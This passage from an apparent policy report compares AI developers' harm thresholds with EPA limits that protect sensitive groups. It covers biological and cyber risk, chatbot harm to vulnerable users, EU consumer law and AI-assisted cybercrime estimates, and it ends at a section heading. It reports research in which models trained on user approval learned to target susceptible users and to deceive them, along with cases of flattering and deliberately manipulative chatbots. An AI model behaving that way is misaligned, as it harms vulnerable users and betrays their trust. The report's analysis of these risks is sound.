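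How well protected the victims are can also affect which weapons a company counts as catastrophic. A known disease with a good vaccine could still cause a catastrophe in a country with no doses. An evaluator thinking of a rich country with enough doses for its whole population might overlook this and decide that a model's help with the disease doesn't meet the threshold. Companies could prevent this mistake without changing any threshold by asking evaluators to assume that vaccines and treatments will reach some places late or not at all.

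There is a stronger case for considering the victim when an attack doesn't spread from person to person. In the example, the weaker country suffers three times as many deaths, and the harm doesn't spread across borders to even out the total. Yet 300 deaths would be far below the scale of COVID-19. Of the six, Google's tracked level seems the most likely to cover such an attack explicitly, although OpenAI's High level includes known chemical threats and sets no minimum number of deaths per attack.

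Because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones, OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses the results to judge models' chemical ability as well. This is a sensible use of limited testing time, but it means OpenAI tests less directly for chemical attacks, where survival may depend heavily on whether the nearest hospital stocks the right treatment.

### Where to put vaccines and treatments

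Differences between health systems matter more for preparing a response than for deciding when to restrict a model. OpenAI says that at its Critical level it will contribute to pandemic preparedness. At its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to write recommendations on early detection and response and share them with policymakers, though it doesn't specify in which countries.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May 2026 that vetted developers and US government partners would get wider access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for work in the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, such abilities need to strengthen societal resilience faster than they increase risk. A vaccine developed by an American partner could save lives anywhere, but the first year of COVID-19 vaccination showed that the rest of the world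 may wait a long time for it.

Sending every extra dose to the poorest country isn't always best. Watson and colleagues estimated that every 10,000 COVID-19 doses prevented about 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones, partly because rich countries had more effective vaccines. But these are averages, and the next dose might well have saved more lives in a poor country, because rich countries went on to vaccinate healthy young adults while many older people elsewhere had received no doses.

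Some useful preparations are fairly simple. For places with few resources, Uyeki and colleagues recommend drips, blood tests to monitor patients' salt levels, and close nursing care. Such equipment and training would also help in natural outbreaks, so the money wouldn't be wasted if nobody ever used an AI model to make a weapon.

### Too little evidence for a number

A threshold could in principle take the victim into account by setting a limit on expected deaths. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biology, as they had for cyberattacks, but concluded that the evidence was too limited.

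Researchers studying cybercrime can check their estimates of all three parts of expected harm (number of attempts, chance of success and harm per success) against real incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that experts have almost no past cases against which to check even careful estimates.

Tests of models don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers a whole attack, is widely trusted in the field, and is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. The closest are Anthropic's trials, which measure how much better people plan with a model's help. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of a warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so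 the rise and the fall could both be due to chance.

Even the written thresholds have proved hard to apply. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its threshold for novel weapons, read literally, might already cover "many models". The following month it revised the threshold to better match the danger it had in mind.

The first two quantities would be no easier to estimate for individual countries, since nobody knows how many attacks to expect worldwide, let alone in Liberia. The third looks easier because natural outbreaks provide real death rates, but the records are often worst where health systems are weakest. In the model used by Watson and colleagues, low-income countries had about 37,000 COVID-19 deaths based on official figures and nearly 1.1 million based on excess deaths, about 30 times as many. The higher figure is itself partly modelled, since many of these countries don't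 register every death.

Comparing countries is somewhat easier than estimating totals. If the same outbreak struck two places, the number of attempts and the chance of success would cancel out, leaving only the difference in deaths. For Ebola, the reported rates suggest that patients in West African units were two to four times as likely to die as those in American and European hospitals. Allowing for chance among the 27 patients widens the range to between no difference and about twelve times. A health ministry could still use this rough range to decide where to store medical supplies, but it would be a poor basis for setting the level at which a developer must restrict a model.

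## Chatbot safety for average and vulnerable users

A chatbot can harm the person using it, whereas an attacker who uses an AI model to break into a clinic or spread a disease harms other people. The developer often can't tell whether the user is a contented adult or a teenager in crisis, and a reply that is safe for the adult may be dangerous for the teenager.

### Small shares of 800 million

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many of the company's users are in serious distress. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to chief executive Sam Altman, as reported in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to that number.

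| What the user's conversations showed in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added together. OpenAI called them initial estimates that might change materially, but it doesn't seem to have published newer ones.

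An average score can hide what happens to groups this small. If a chatbot responded badly to every user with signs of psychosis or mania and well to everybody else, it would still score 99.93% overall, although 560,000 people would have received bad responses in a single week. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users might not reveal the problem, because about half of such trials would include nobody from the group.

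The rates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts existed long before chatbots, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for mentions of AI in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read those patients' notes by hand. In 28 cases, they judged that using a chatbot had worsened the patient's psychosis. The chatbot mostly seemed to amplify symptoms the patient already had, and it seemed to set off symptoms in someone previously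 healthy in only three cases.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. People in a first episode may not realise that they are becoming ill, so they may be unable to warn the chatbot.

Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causation. They probably also missed cases, since a doctor who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to write down. They suggest that their rate of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but those count anyone who showed possible signs in one week, whatever the cause. The 0.013% counts only patients whose notes linked worse symptoms to a chatbot at any time in more than three years.

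### The same advice for different people

Advice to fast for a day is harmless for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a safety rating changes when the evaluator knows who is asking.

The questions were based on Reddit posts from people seeking advice about health or money, with six questions on each of eight themes. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the client. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client.

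| Client's vulnerability | Rating for a generic user | Rating for this client |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, financial advice | 5 | About 5 |
| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The generic rating was about right or slightly too low for clients with few problems, and much too high for those with many.

Users may mention some of their circumstances, so in a second experiment the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The facts that users said they would share were very similar to those that professionals considered most relevant, so it made little difference which list the researchers used. The remaining gap therefore doesn't seem to come from users mentioning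 the wrong things.

The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts. The professionals also wrote the profiles with the risks of bad advice in mind, and a model told that someone is poor, ill and alone might mark down almost any answer. Researchers could test for this by including answers that doctors or financial advisers had already judged safe for the person in the profile. The models are also old now. The experiment is still good evidence that a rating for a generic user doesn't apply to everyone, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed.

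### Training a chatbot on users' approval

A chatbot can also learn to treat susceptible users worse than others without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small open-weight models and simulated users who gave each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained the models to produce more of the kinds of replies that earned a thumbs up.

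In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as before training. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in a simulated booking service the model stopped lying about failed bookings and turned to another deception, talking users out of booking.

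The experiment shows that this kind of training can lead a chatbot to single out a small group, but it doesn't show that any company's chatbot has done so. The simulated users were also simpler than real people. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible, although the effect persisted when the researchers left that hint out.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report, Altman and other leaders had begun receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The report concluded that OpenAI had made the chatbot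 riskier for some users by trying to make it appeal to more people.

According to an excerpt from that report in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a study of heavy users gave safety researchers the idea of prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI set the idea aside for months. The MIT laboratory that worked on the study later found that a newer model handled simulated mental health crises much better.

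Nobody has shown that GPT-4o picked out susceptible users as the experimental model did. But even a chatbot that flatters everyone equally will do the most harm to people whose false beliefs most need challenging.

### Manipulation in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About two thirds then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them one way. The rest read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards the researchers measured whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

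In half of the chatbot conversations, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy experiments, it used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it had these instructions and in 8.8% when it had only a goal to pursue. But more manipulation often made no difference to the outcome. Compared with the cards, the chatbot was most effective on investments and least effective on health.

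Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, but not always in the same direction. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to act, but fewer strengthened their existing beliefs. So a developer can't assume that people in a poorer country are simply easier to manipulate.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about AI than it appears. To compare countries, Akbulut and colleagues combined the experimental groups, apparently including the people who only read cards. If Indians are more willing to sign petitions regardless of who asks, the test would show a difference between countries even if the chatbot had the same effect in each. A better test would measure the gap between the chatbot and card groups in each country and compare those gaps.

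The study did not test vulnerable groups, which the researchers leave to future work. If its 10,101 participants resembled ChatGPT's users, about seven would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, too few to study across nine experiments with three groups each. Researchers would have to recruit such people deliberately, and they could not ethically try to manipulate them in ways that might worsen their condition. Evidence about the people at greatest risk will therefore have to come mostly from medical records, simulated conversations and past chats.

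### Which results can stop a release

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for its models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Each of the three test sets in its report has more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and an automated grader checks whether the model's replies follow the company's guidelines.

| Test | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
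|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. By testing these hard cases separately, OpenAI avoids the problem of the 99.93% average. Clinicians also found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o.

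OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a score that a model must reach before release. The company can still hold back a model that scores badly, but no published rule requires it to. The release rules in its Preparedness Framework apply only to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself.

OpenAI removed persuasion from that list in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Emotional dependence that grows over months would probably not qualify, because the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A single suicide would meet that condition but fall far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A rare effect on users could in theory reach that scale, because one extra death for every 400,000 users would mean 2,000 deaths among 800 million. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT has such an effect, but a developer can't dismiss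 a risk just because it affects a small share of users.

Google made the opposite decision and has a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google then has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and can't make the model generally available until an internal body approves the case.

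Even so, this threshold would probably do little for a user with delusions. Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone exploits the model to cause harm. But when a chatbot affirms a user's delusions because it tends to agree with everyone, nobody is exploiting it. The threshold also doesn't mention how easily the user is influenced. Google argues against very strict security for models that reach the threshold, partly because society can defend itself against manipulation, but a lonely person who talks mainly to a chatbot may have few of those defences.

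OpenAI's tests are closer to what vulnerable users need, while Google's rule has more force. A minimum score on tests like OpenAI's would combine these strengths, but it would be hard to set. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so requiring near-perfect scores would partly test whether a model shared the guideline writers' preferences. A minimum would be easier to justify for the clearest failures, such as giving instructions for suicide.

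For minors, the public evidence is thinner and partly conflicting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor, but gives no figures. A month later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both could be right, since the protections could have improved and still be inadequate.

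### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

European consumer law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, regulators and courts usually judge a sales practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Because this is a legal standard rather than a statistical one, a judge can apply it without a survey. In 2024 the EU's highest court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions.

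The directive has a second standard for practices likely to distort the decisions of only a clearly identifiable group. If the group's members are particularly vulnerable because of age, credulity, or mental or physical infirmity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect, the court considers an average member of that group instead.

Suppose a companion chatbot tells users who try to cancel their subscription that it will be heartbroken without them. A careful adult would probably cancel anyway, so the practice might pass the general test. But a court that considered the effect on an average 14-year-old could well decide that it fails. Now that OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or emotional dependence, a chatbot company would also struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such users.

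The directive covers people's decisions as consumers, such as whether to buy or cancel. A free chatbot that strengthens a delusion may therefore fall outside it, although the European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use an online service as a consumer decision.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which need not be financial.

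| Legal test | Whose reaction matters | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law, general | A reasonably informed and careful consumer | A distorted consumer decision |
| Consumer law, vulnerable group | An average member of that group | A distorted consumer decision |
| AI Act ban | The person or group whose vulnerability the system exploits | Significant harm, actual or likely |

Significant harm to one person can be enough to violate the AI Act, whereas the American state laws set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Act can apply even if nobody intended the system to distort the person's behaviour, and the harm can build up over time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

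The ban still leaves gaps. It isn't clear whether a chatbot "exploits" a delusion merely by agreeing with it. The Act's definition of disability concerns long-term impairments, so someone in a first psychotic episode might not qualify. Bergson and colleagues found that many of the affected patients were having a first episode. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold for harm in their experiments than the Act's "significant harm", partly because many small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

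### The costs of treating some users differently

To protect vulnerable users individually, a chatbot first has to identify them. That means inferring people's health, age or state of mind, which they may never have chosen to reveal.

OpenAI has started doing this in a limited way. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that a model writes about signs of danger in earlier chats, so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. In tests where the danger became clear only across several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks of suicide, self-harm or violence. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but an error in a note could still affect later conversations.

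Knowing who is vulnerable also makes it easier to take advantage of them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained caused harm by recognising susceptible users. A company that identifies vulnerable users to protect them therefore needs to keep that information out of advertising and any training that rewards longer use.

Misclassification is hard to avoid because the groups are so small. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

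| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shows signs | 504,000 | 56,000 |
| Shows no signs | 8.0 million | 791.4 million |

Only about 6% of the flagged users would show real signs. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease. How much the errors matter depends on what a flag triggers. Eight million people could tolerate a gentler tone or a suggestion to take a break, but calling the police about each of them would be a disaster.

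Stricter treatment can also be paternalistic. An adult with depression may want a frank answer about a medicine's side effects and get a helpline number instead. This does the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask, and Kempermann and colleagues expect chatbots to become a more important source of advice for people who struggle to reach professionals. Aiming to help users doesn't guarantee treating them well either. Williams and colleagues found that deceiving users was often justified in their model's written reasoning as being for the users' own good.

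Developers can avoid many of these drawbacks by testing for vulnerable users without trying to identify them. Evaluators can use invented profiles, as Kempermann and colleagues did, so that no real person has to reveal personal information. If the tests show that a reply is dangerous for some users, the developer can often change it for everybody, much as regulators set some pollution limits low enough to protect the people most easily harmed. For example, a chatbot can refuse to confirm that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts without disadvantaging other users.

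This works less well when good advice for one person is bad for another. Warning everybody against fasting would be needlessly cautious for most people, but never mentioning the danger could kill someone who takes insulin. A chatbot could ask whether the user takes any medication before it answers, leaving the user to decide what to reveal.

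## Air and pesticide limits set for sensitive groups

Since the 1970s, American regulators have set some pollution limits to protect the people most easily harmed. A sensitive group is one harmed by exposures most people tolerate, such as people with asthma on a smoggy day. To protect such groups from air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first chooses the group, then works out a limit that is safe for nearly all its members. To protect them from pesticides, it starts from a dose that seems harmless to animals and divides it by standard safety factors.

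### Whom an air limit protects

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". A 1970 Senate committee report explains that this protection extends to especially sensitive people, such as those with asthma or emphysema. The margin is meant to protect against hazards that research has not yet identified.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the limits as protecting the most sensitive populations. Under the Senate report, EPA considers a representative sample of the sensitive group and doesn't have to protect its single most sensitive member. Suppose one of a city's 50,000 people with asthma has an attack at the faintest trace of soot. A limit set for her would be close to zero, and the city would have to ban cars and cooking fires. Because EPA looks at how a cross-section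 of people with asthma respond, she may still fall ill in air that meets the standard.

The rule doesn't specify how many members of a group must suffer before EPA has to act. In the 1990s EPA decided not to set a limit for short bursts of sulphur dioxide, which can bring on asthma attacks, because it did not consider the attacks a public health problem. In a ruling reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1998), an appeals court sent the decision back because EPA had not adequately explained that conclusion. EPA set a one-hour limit in 2010.

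### How EPA calculated the lead limit

In 1978 EPA limited lead in the air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), and the lead industry sued. In the court's opinion, *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980), Judge Wright explained in detail how EPA calculated the limit.

EPA designed the limit for children aged one to five. Lead harms them at lower levels than adults, and they take in more of it because they put their hands and other objects in their mouths. The agency then took five steps, measuring lead in the blood in micrograms per decilitre (µg/dl):

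1. It chose 30 µg/dl as the highest safe level for an individual child. At that level, EPA judged, lead's interference with the production of haem, which carries oxygen in the blood, became serious enough to count as harm. Symptoms of anaemia began at 40 and damage to the nervous system at 50.
2. It decided to keep 99.5% of young children below that level.
3. It calculated that the average child would then have to be at 15 µg/dl.
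4. It subtracted 12 µg/dl for lead from food and other sources, which left 3 for the air.
5. It estimated that each µg/m³ of lead in the air adds 2 µg/dl to a child's blood, which gave a limit of 1.5 µg/m³.

The choice of group made a large difference to the limit. Interference with haem first appears in men at blood levels about 10 µg/dl higher than in children. The last column of the table shows what the limit might have been if EPA had set it for men, with a safe level 10 µg/dl higher and everything else the same.

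| | Young children (actual) | Adult men (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest safe level in one person's blood | 30 µg/dl | 40 µg/dl |
| Average that keeps 99.5% below it | 15 µg/dl | 20 µg/dl |
| Lead from sources other than air | 12 µg/dl | 12 µg/dl |
| Amount left for air | 3 µg/dl | 8 µg/dl |
| Limit on lead in the air | 1.5 µg/m³ | 4 µg/m³ |

A limit of 4 would have been close to the 5 µg/m³ that many in the industry wanted.

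The 99.5% target also allowed some harm. The United States had about 20 million children under five, so if they had all breathed air at the limit, about 100,000 would have been above the safe level.

The third step depends on how much children differ. EPA's figures imply a geometric standard deviation of about 1.3 (a measure of spread on which 1 means no variation). If it had been 1.5, the average would have had to fall to about 10.6 µg/dl. Food and other sources already contributed 12, so no limit on lead in the air would have been strict enough.

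The industry's trade association accepted the choice of children as the sensitive group and the 99.5% target, but argued that the effect on haem at 30 µg/dl was a biological response with no significance for health. The court upheld EPA's judgement because Congress had told the agency to err on the side of caution and did not require a medical consensus that an effect was clearly harmful. The margin of safety still proved too small, and in 2008 EPA cut the limit to 0.15 µg/m³, a tenth of the original.

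### Costs, soot and the courts

A mining company, St. Joe Minerals, also argued that EPA should have considered what the lead limit would cost. The court said that EPA could not consider costs when setting these limits, and that anyone who found them unaffordable should go to Congress. When it announced the limit, EPA had already promised to study the economic effects for 18 months, and said it might ask for changes to the Act if those effects were out of proportion to the health benefits.

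The Supreme Court confirmed the ban on considering costs in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards*. The ban has been challenged again in a dispute over soot, or fine particles. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³, just below 9.3, the lowest average concentration in the key American studies linking soot to ill health. After a change of president, the Department of Justice's *DOJ Motion for Vacatur Chamber v. EPA D.C. Circuit* (2025) asked the appeals court to strike down the limit, arguing in part that EPA had "unreasonably ignored costs".

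The D.C. Circuit refused on 26 June 2026. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) quotes the lead case on why EPA may not consider costs, and accepts EPA's concern for people who live where soot is worst. Soot has no known safe level, so EPA had to judge how much harm to allow, and the court let that judgement stand. Whether an area can meet a limit matters only during enforcement, when EPA can make allowances case by case.

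In July another court ordered EPA to identify the areas that violate the new limit by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). On 28 August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule That’s Restricting* (2026). The petition published by the Kentucky Attorney General challenges the ban on considering costs and feasibility when EPA revises a limit early. The Supreme Court does not appear to have acted on it yet, so the limit of 9 µg/m³ stands for now.

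### Dividing a pesticide dose by a thousand

The federal statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a "safe" level of pesticide residue in food as one with "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added special rules for infants and children. As of 2026, the U.S. Code still required EPA to consider what children eat, how their nervous systems differ from adults', their exposure before birth, and the combined effect of chemicals that do harm in the same way.

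EPA usually starts with the highest dose at which researchers saw no harm in animals. It divides that dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The 1996 Act requires a further factor of ten for children unless EPA can justify a different one. The table shows these steps for an invented pesticide, with doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

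| Step | Divide by | Resulting dose |
|---|---|---|
| No harm seen in rats | – | 5 |
| Differences between species | 10 | 0.5 |
| Differences among people | 10 | 0.05 |
| Extra protection for children | 10 | 0.005 |

Suppose a 15 kg child takes in 0.09 mg of the pesticide a day from fruit, water and house dust. That is 0.006 mg per kilogram of body weight, a fifth above the limit, so EPA could not approve the residue. A 75 kg adult who takes in the same amount gets only 0.0012 mg per kilogram. Children need protection both because they may be more sensitive and because the same amount of pesticide is a larger dose for a smaller body.

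EPA may use a smaller children's factor only if reliable data show that infants and children would still be safe. According to its guidance, EPA considers how susceptible the young are, whether the two ordinary factors already protect them, and whether its estimate of their exposure is adequate. If good studies of the invented pesticide showed that young rats were no more sensitive than adult ones, EPA might reduce the factor to 3 or even 1. With a factor of 3, the limit would rise to about 0.017 and the child's exposure would be acceptable.

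Consumer Reports (2013) points out that the extra factor makes little difference for a pesticide with low toxicity or low exposure, because actual doses are already far below the safe dose. For a high-risk pesticide, it can threaten the product's approval. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, accused EPA of unlawfully reducing the factor for the insecticide dichlorvos and of relying improperly on a human study. EPA's *Dichlorvos (DDVP); Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand* rejected the objections.

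### Weaknesses of the safety factors

The factors of ten are conventions, based on a 1954 proposal by two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration to divide by 100. No experiment shows that people differ in sensitivity by exactly a factor of ten. The true range is smaller for some chemicals, which makes their limits stricter than necessary, and may be larger for others. The starting dose is uncertain too. If none of 20 rats shows harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 17%, by the statistical method used earlier for AISI's test runs.

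Data on sensitive groups is often missing, partly because researchers can't ethically test pesticides on children. Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues (1998), lawyers who worked with the pesticide industry, thought the new law would be workable only if EPA relied on good data and allowed enough time to collect it. Companies have a reason to collect it, because the full children's factor applies until reliable data justifies a smaller one. EPA also has to decide which groups to consider. Campaigners have argued that farm children should count as a separate group, since they are exposed to spray as well as to residues in food.

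EPA must ignore costs when it sets an air limit, but they can affect how and when an area meets it. The basic safety test for pesticides in food also ignores costs, but the statute makes an exception for some pesticides whose harm has no known safe dose, such as those that may cause cancer. EPA can keep an existing limit for one of these pesticides if losing it would create a greater health risk or seriously disrupt the food supply. The law still caps the added risk, and the limit must satisfy the rules for children. Under a separate licensing law, EPA weighs a pesticide's other risks against its economic benefits.

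### What AI developers could borrow

Like EPA, an AI developer could state which group it means to protect and what share of that group it expects to keep safe. EPA's wording let the lead industry see exactly which assumptions to dispute. A clinic can't identify the assumptions made about it in a cyber threshold that doesn't mention the victim.

The representative-sample rule would also help answer the objection that a threshold based on weak victims would cover almost every model. A developer could test its model against typical small clinics with old software and nobody monitoring the network, rather than against the one clinic that never changed its default password. That clinic would remain in danger, as the person with the most severe asthma does, and would need other help.

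When EPA lacks data on children, it keeps the stricter limit. AI developers could also assume that a model is dangerous to weakly defended networks until tests show otherwise. Currently, a lack of data on clinics usually has no effect on a developer's threshold.

The more lead children got from other sources, the less EPA allowed in the air. If food had added 14 µg/dl to children's blood lead instead of 12, the air limit would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.5 µg/m³. Many AI developers do the opposite by looking at marginal risk, so a new model seems to add less danger the more dangerous attackers' existing tools already are. EPA's method makes sense because lead from every source adds up in the same child. The risks from AI models add up in this way only if a second model lets criminals attack more clinics or succeed more often, not if it merely replaces the first.

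### Where the comparison breaks down

The safety factors themselves can't be applied to AI models, because a model's ability can't be measured in a standard unit the way a chemical dose can. A model's score on a cyber range depends on the network, the tools and how long the model may work. Dividing the score by ten would also mean little. Cutting a model's success rate from 3 runs in 10 to 3 in 100 wouldn't make it safe for clinics, because an attacker can run it a hundred times.

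Attackers also choose their victims and adapt to defences. The person who broke into more than 600 firewalls left well-protected systems alone and went after weaker ones, whereas the amount of lead in the air doesn't depend on how easily it harms the children breathing it. Suppose criminals attack 20 of a region's 100 clinics each month, choosing at random. If half the clinics improve their security and the criminals make all 20 attacks on the rest, each remaining clinic's monthly risk doubles from 20% to 40%. Protecting half the children from lead would not double the dose for the others. The chemical comparison fits vulnerable chatbot users better, because a chatbot can harm them without anyone attacking them.

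"Sensitive" has a narrower meaning in air regulation than "vulnerable" does for AI. EPA considers who falls ill at a lower dose and who breathes the worst air, but not who can afford to miss a month's work. Vulnerability to AI also depends on the ability to recover from harm. For example, a clinic's systems may be no easier to break into than a bank branch's, but the clinic may be the only one that has to close afterwards.

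AI risk ratings also change faster than air limits. The Clean Air Act requires a full review of each limit every five years, and the deadline for listing areas that violate EPA's soot rule falls nearly three years after the rule was issued. OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated another, GPT-6 Astra, Critical about seven months later. AI developers would therefore need to update their tests much more often than EPA does, even if they kept protecting the same groups.

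## Estimating harm separately for each group of victims

The EPA could set a lead limit for young children because it had figures for how lead affects them. A developer that wanted to protect clinics in the same way would need to estimate its model's harm to clinics separately from its harm to banks. Anterola and colleagues partly did this in a calculation of AI-assisted cybercrime published in July 2026.

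### The expected-harm calculation

Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they calculate the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × average loss per success

They estimate how much harm AI adds to each kind of attack, then add up the ten results. They keep the loss per successful attack the same with and without AI, but AI can affect that loss too. In 2025, for example, a criminal used Claude to set ransoms.

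The table shows four of the ten kinds, for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview that anyone can use online.

| Attack | Attempts without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware, small and medium firms | 500,000 | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
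| Ransomware, larger companies | 50,000 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Zero-day attacks, hardened organisations | 2,500 | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |

The ten kinds together add $67.9 billion a year. Small and medium firms account for over 130 times as much of this as hardened organisations, which seems to support the complaint about thresholds. But most of the inputs are the paper's own assumptions, as it states.

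The best-supported input is the total harm from cybercrime without AI, about $500 billion a year. Other researchers estimated it from victim surveys and security spending, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues then chose numbers of attempts, success rates and losses for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion. Raising the estimated harm from one kind of attack therefore means lowering it for another.

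The 60% success rate against larger companies comes from The Last Ones, an AISI range that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. The range is undefended, so the rate fits a clinic better than a large company. Using 60% instead of 30% for small firms would have doubled their added harm to $16.5 billion.

These figures also cover only the extra attempts. If existing gangs used the model too and their success rate against small firms rose from 20% to 30%, that would add $27.5 billion. For hardened organisations, each percentage point rise in existing attackers' success rate would add $1.25 billion. The ranking of the two groups therefore depends a good deal on which attackers the model helps.

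### Who can use the model

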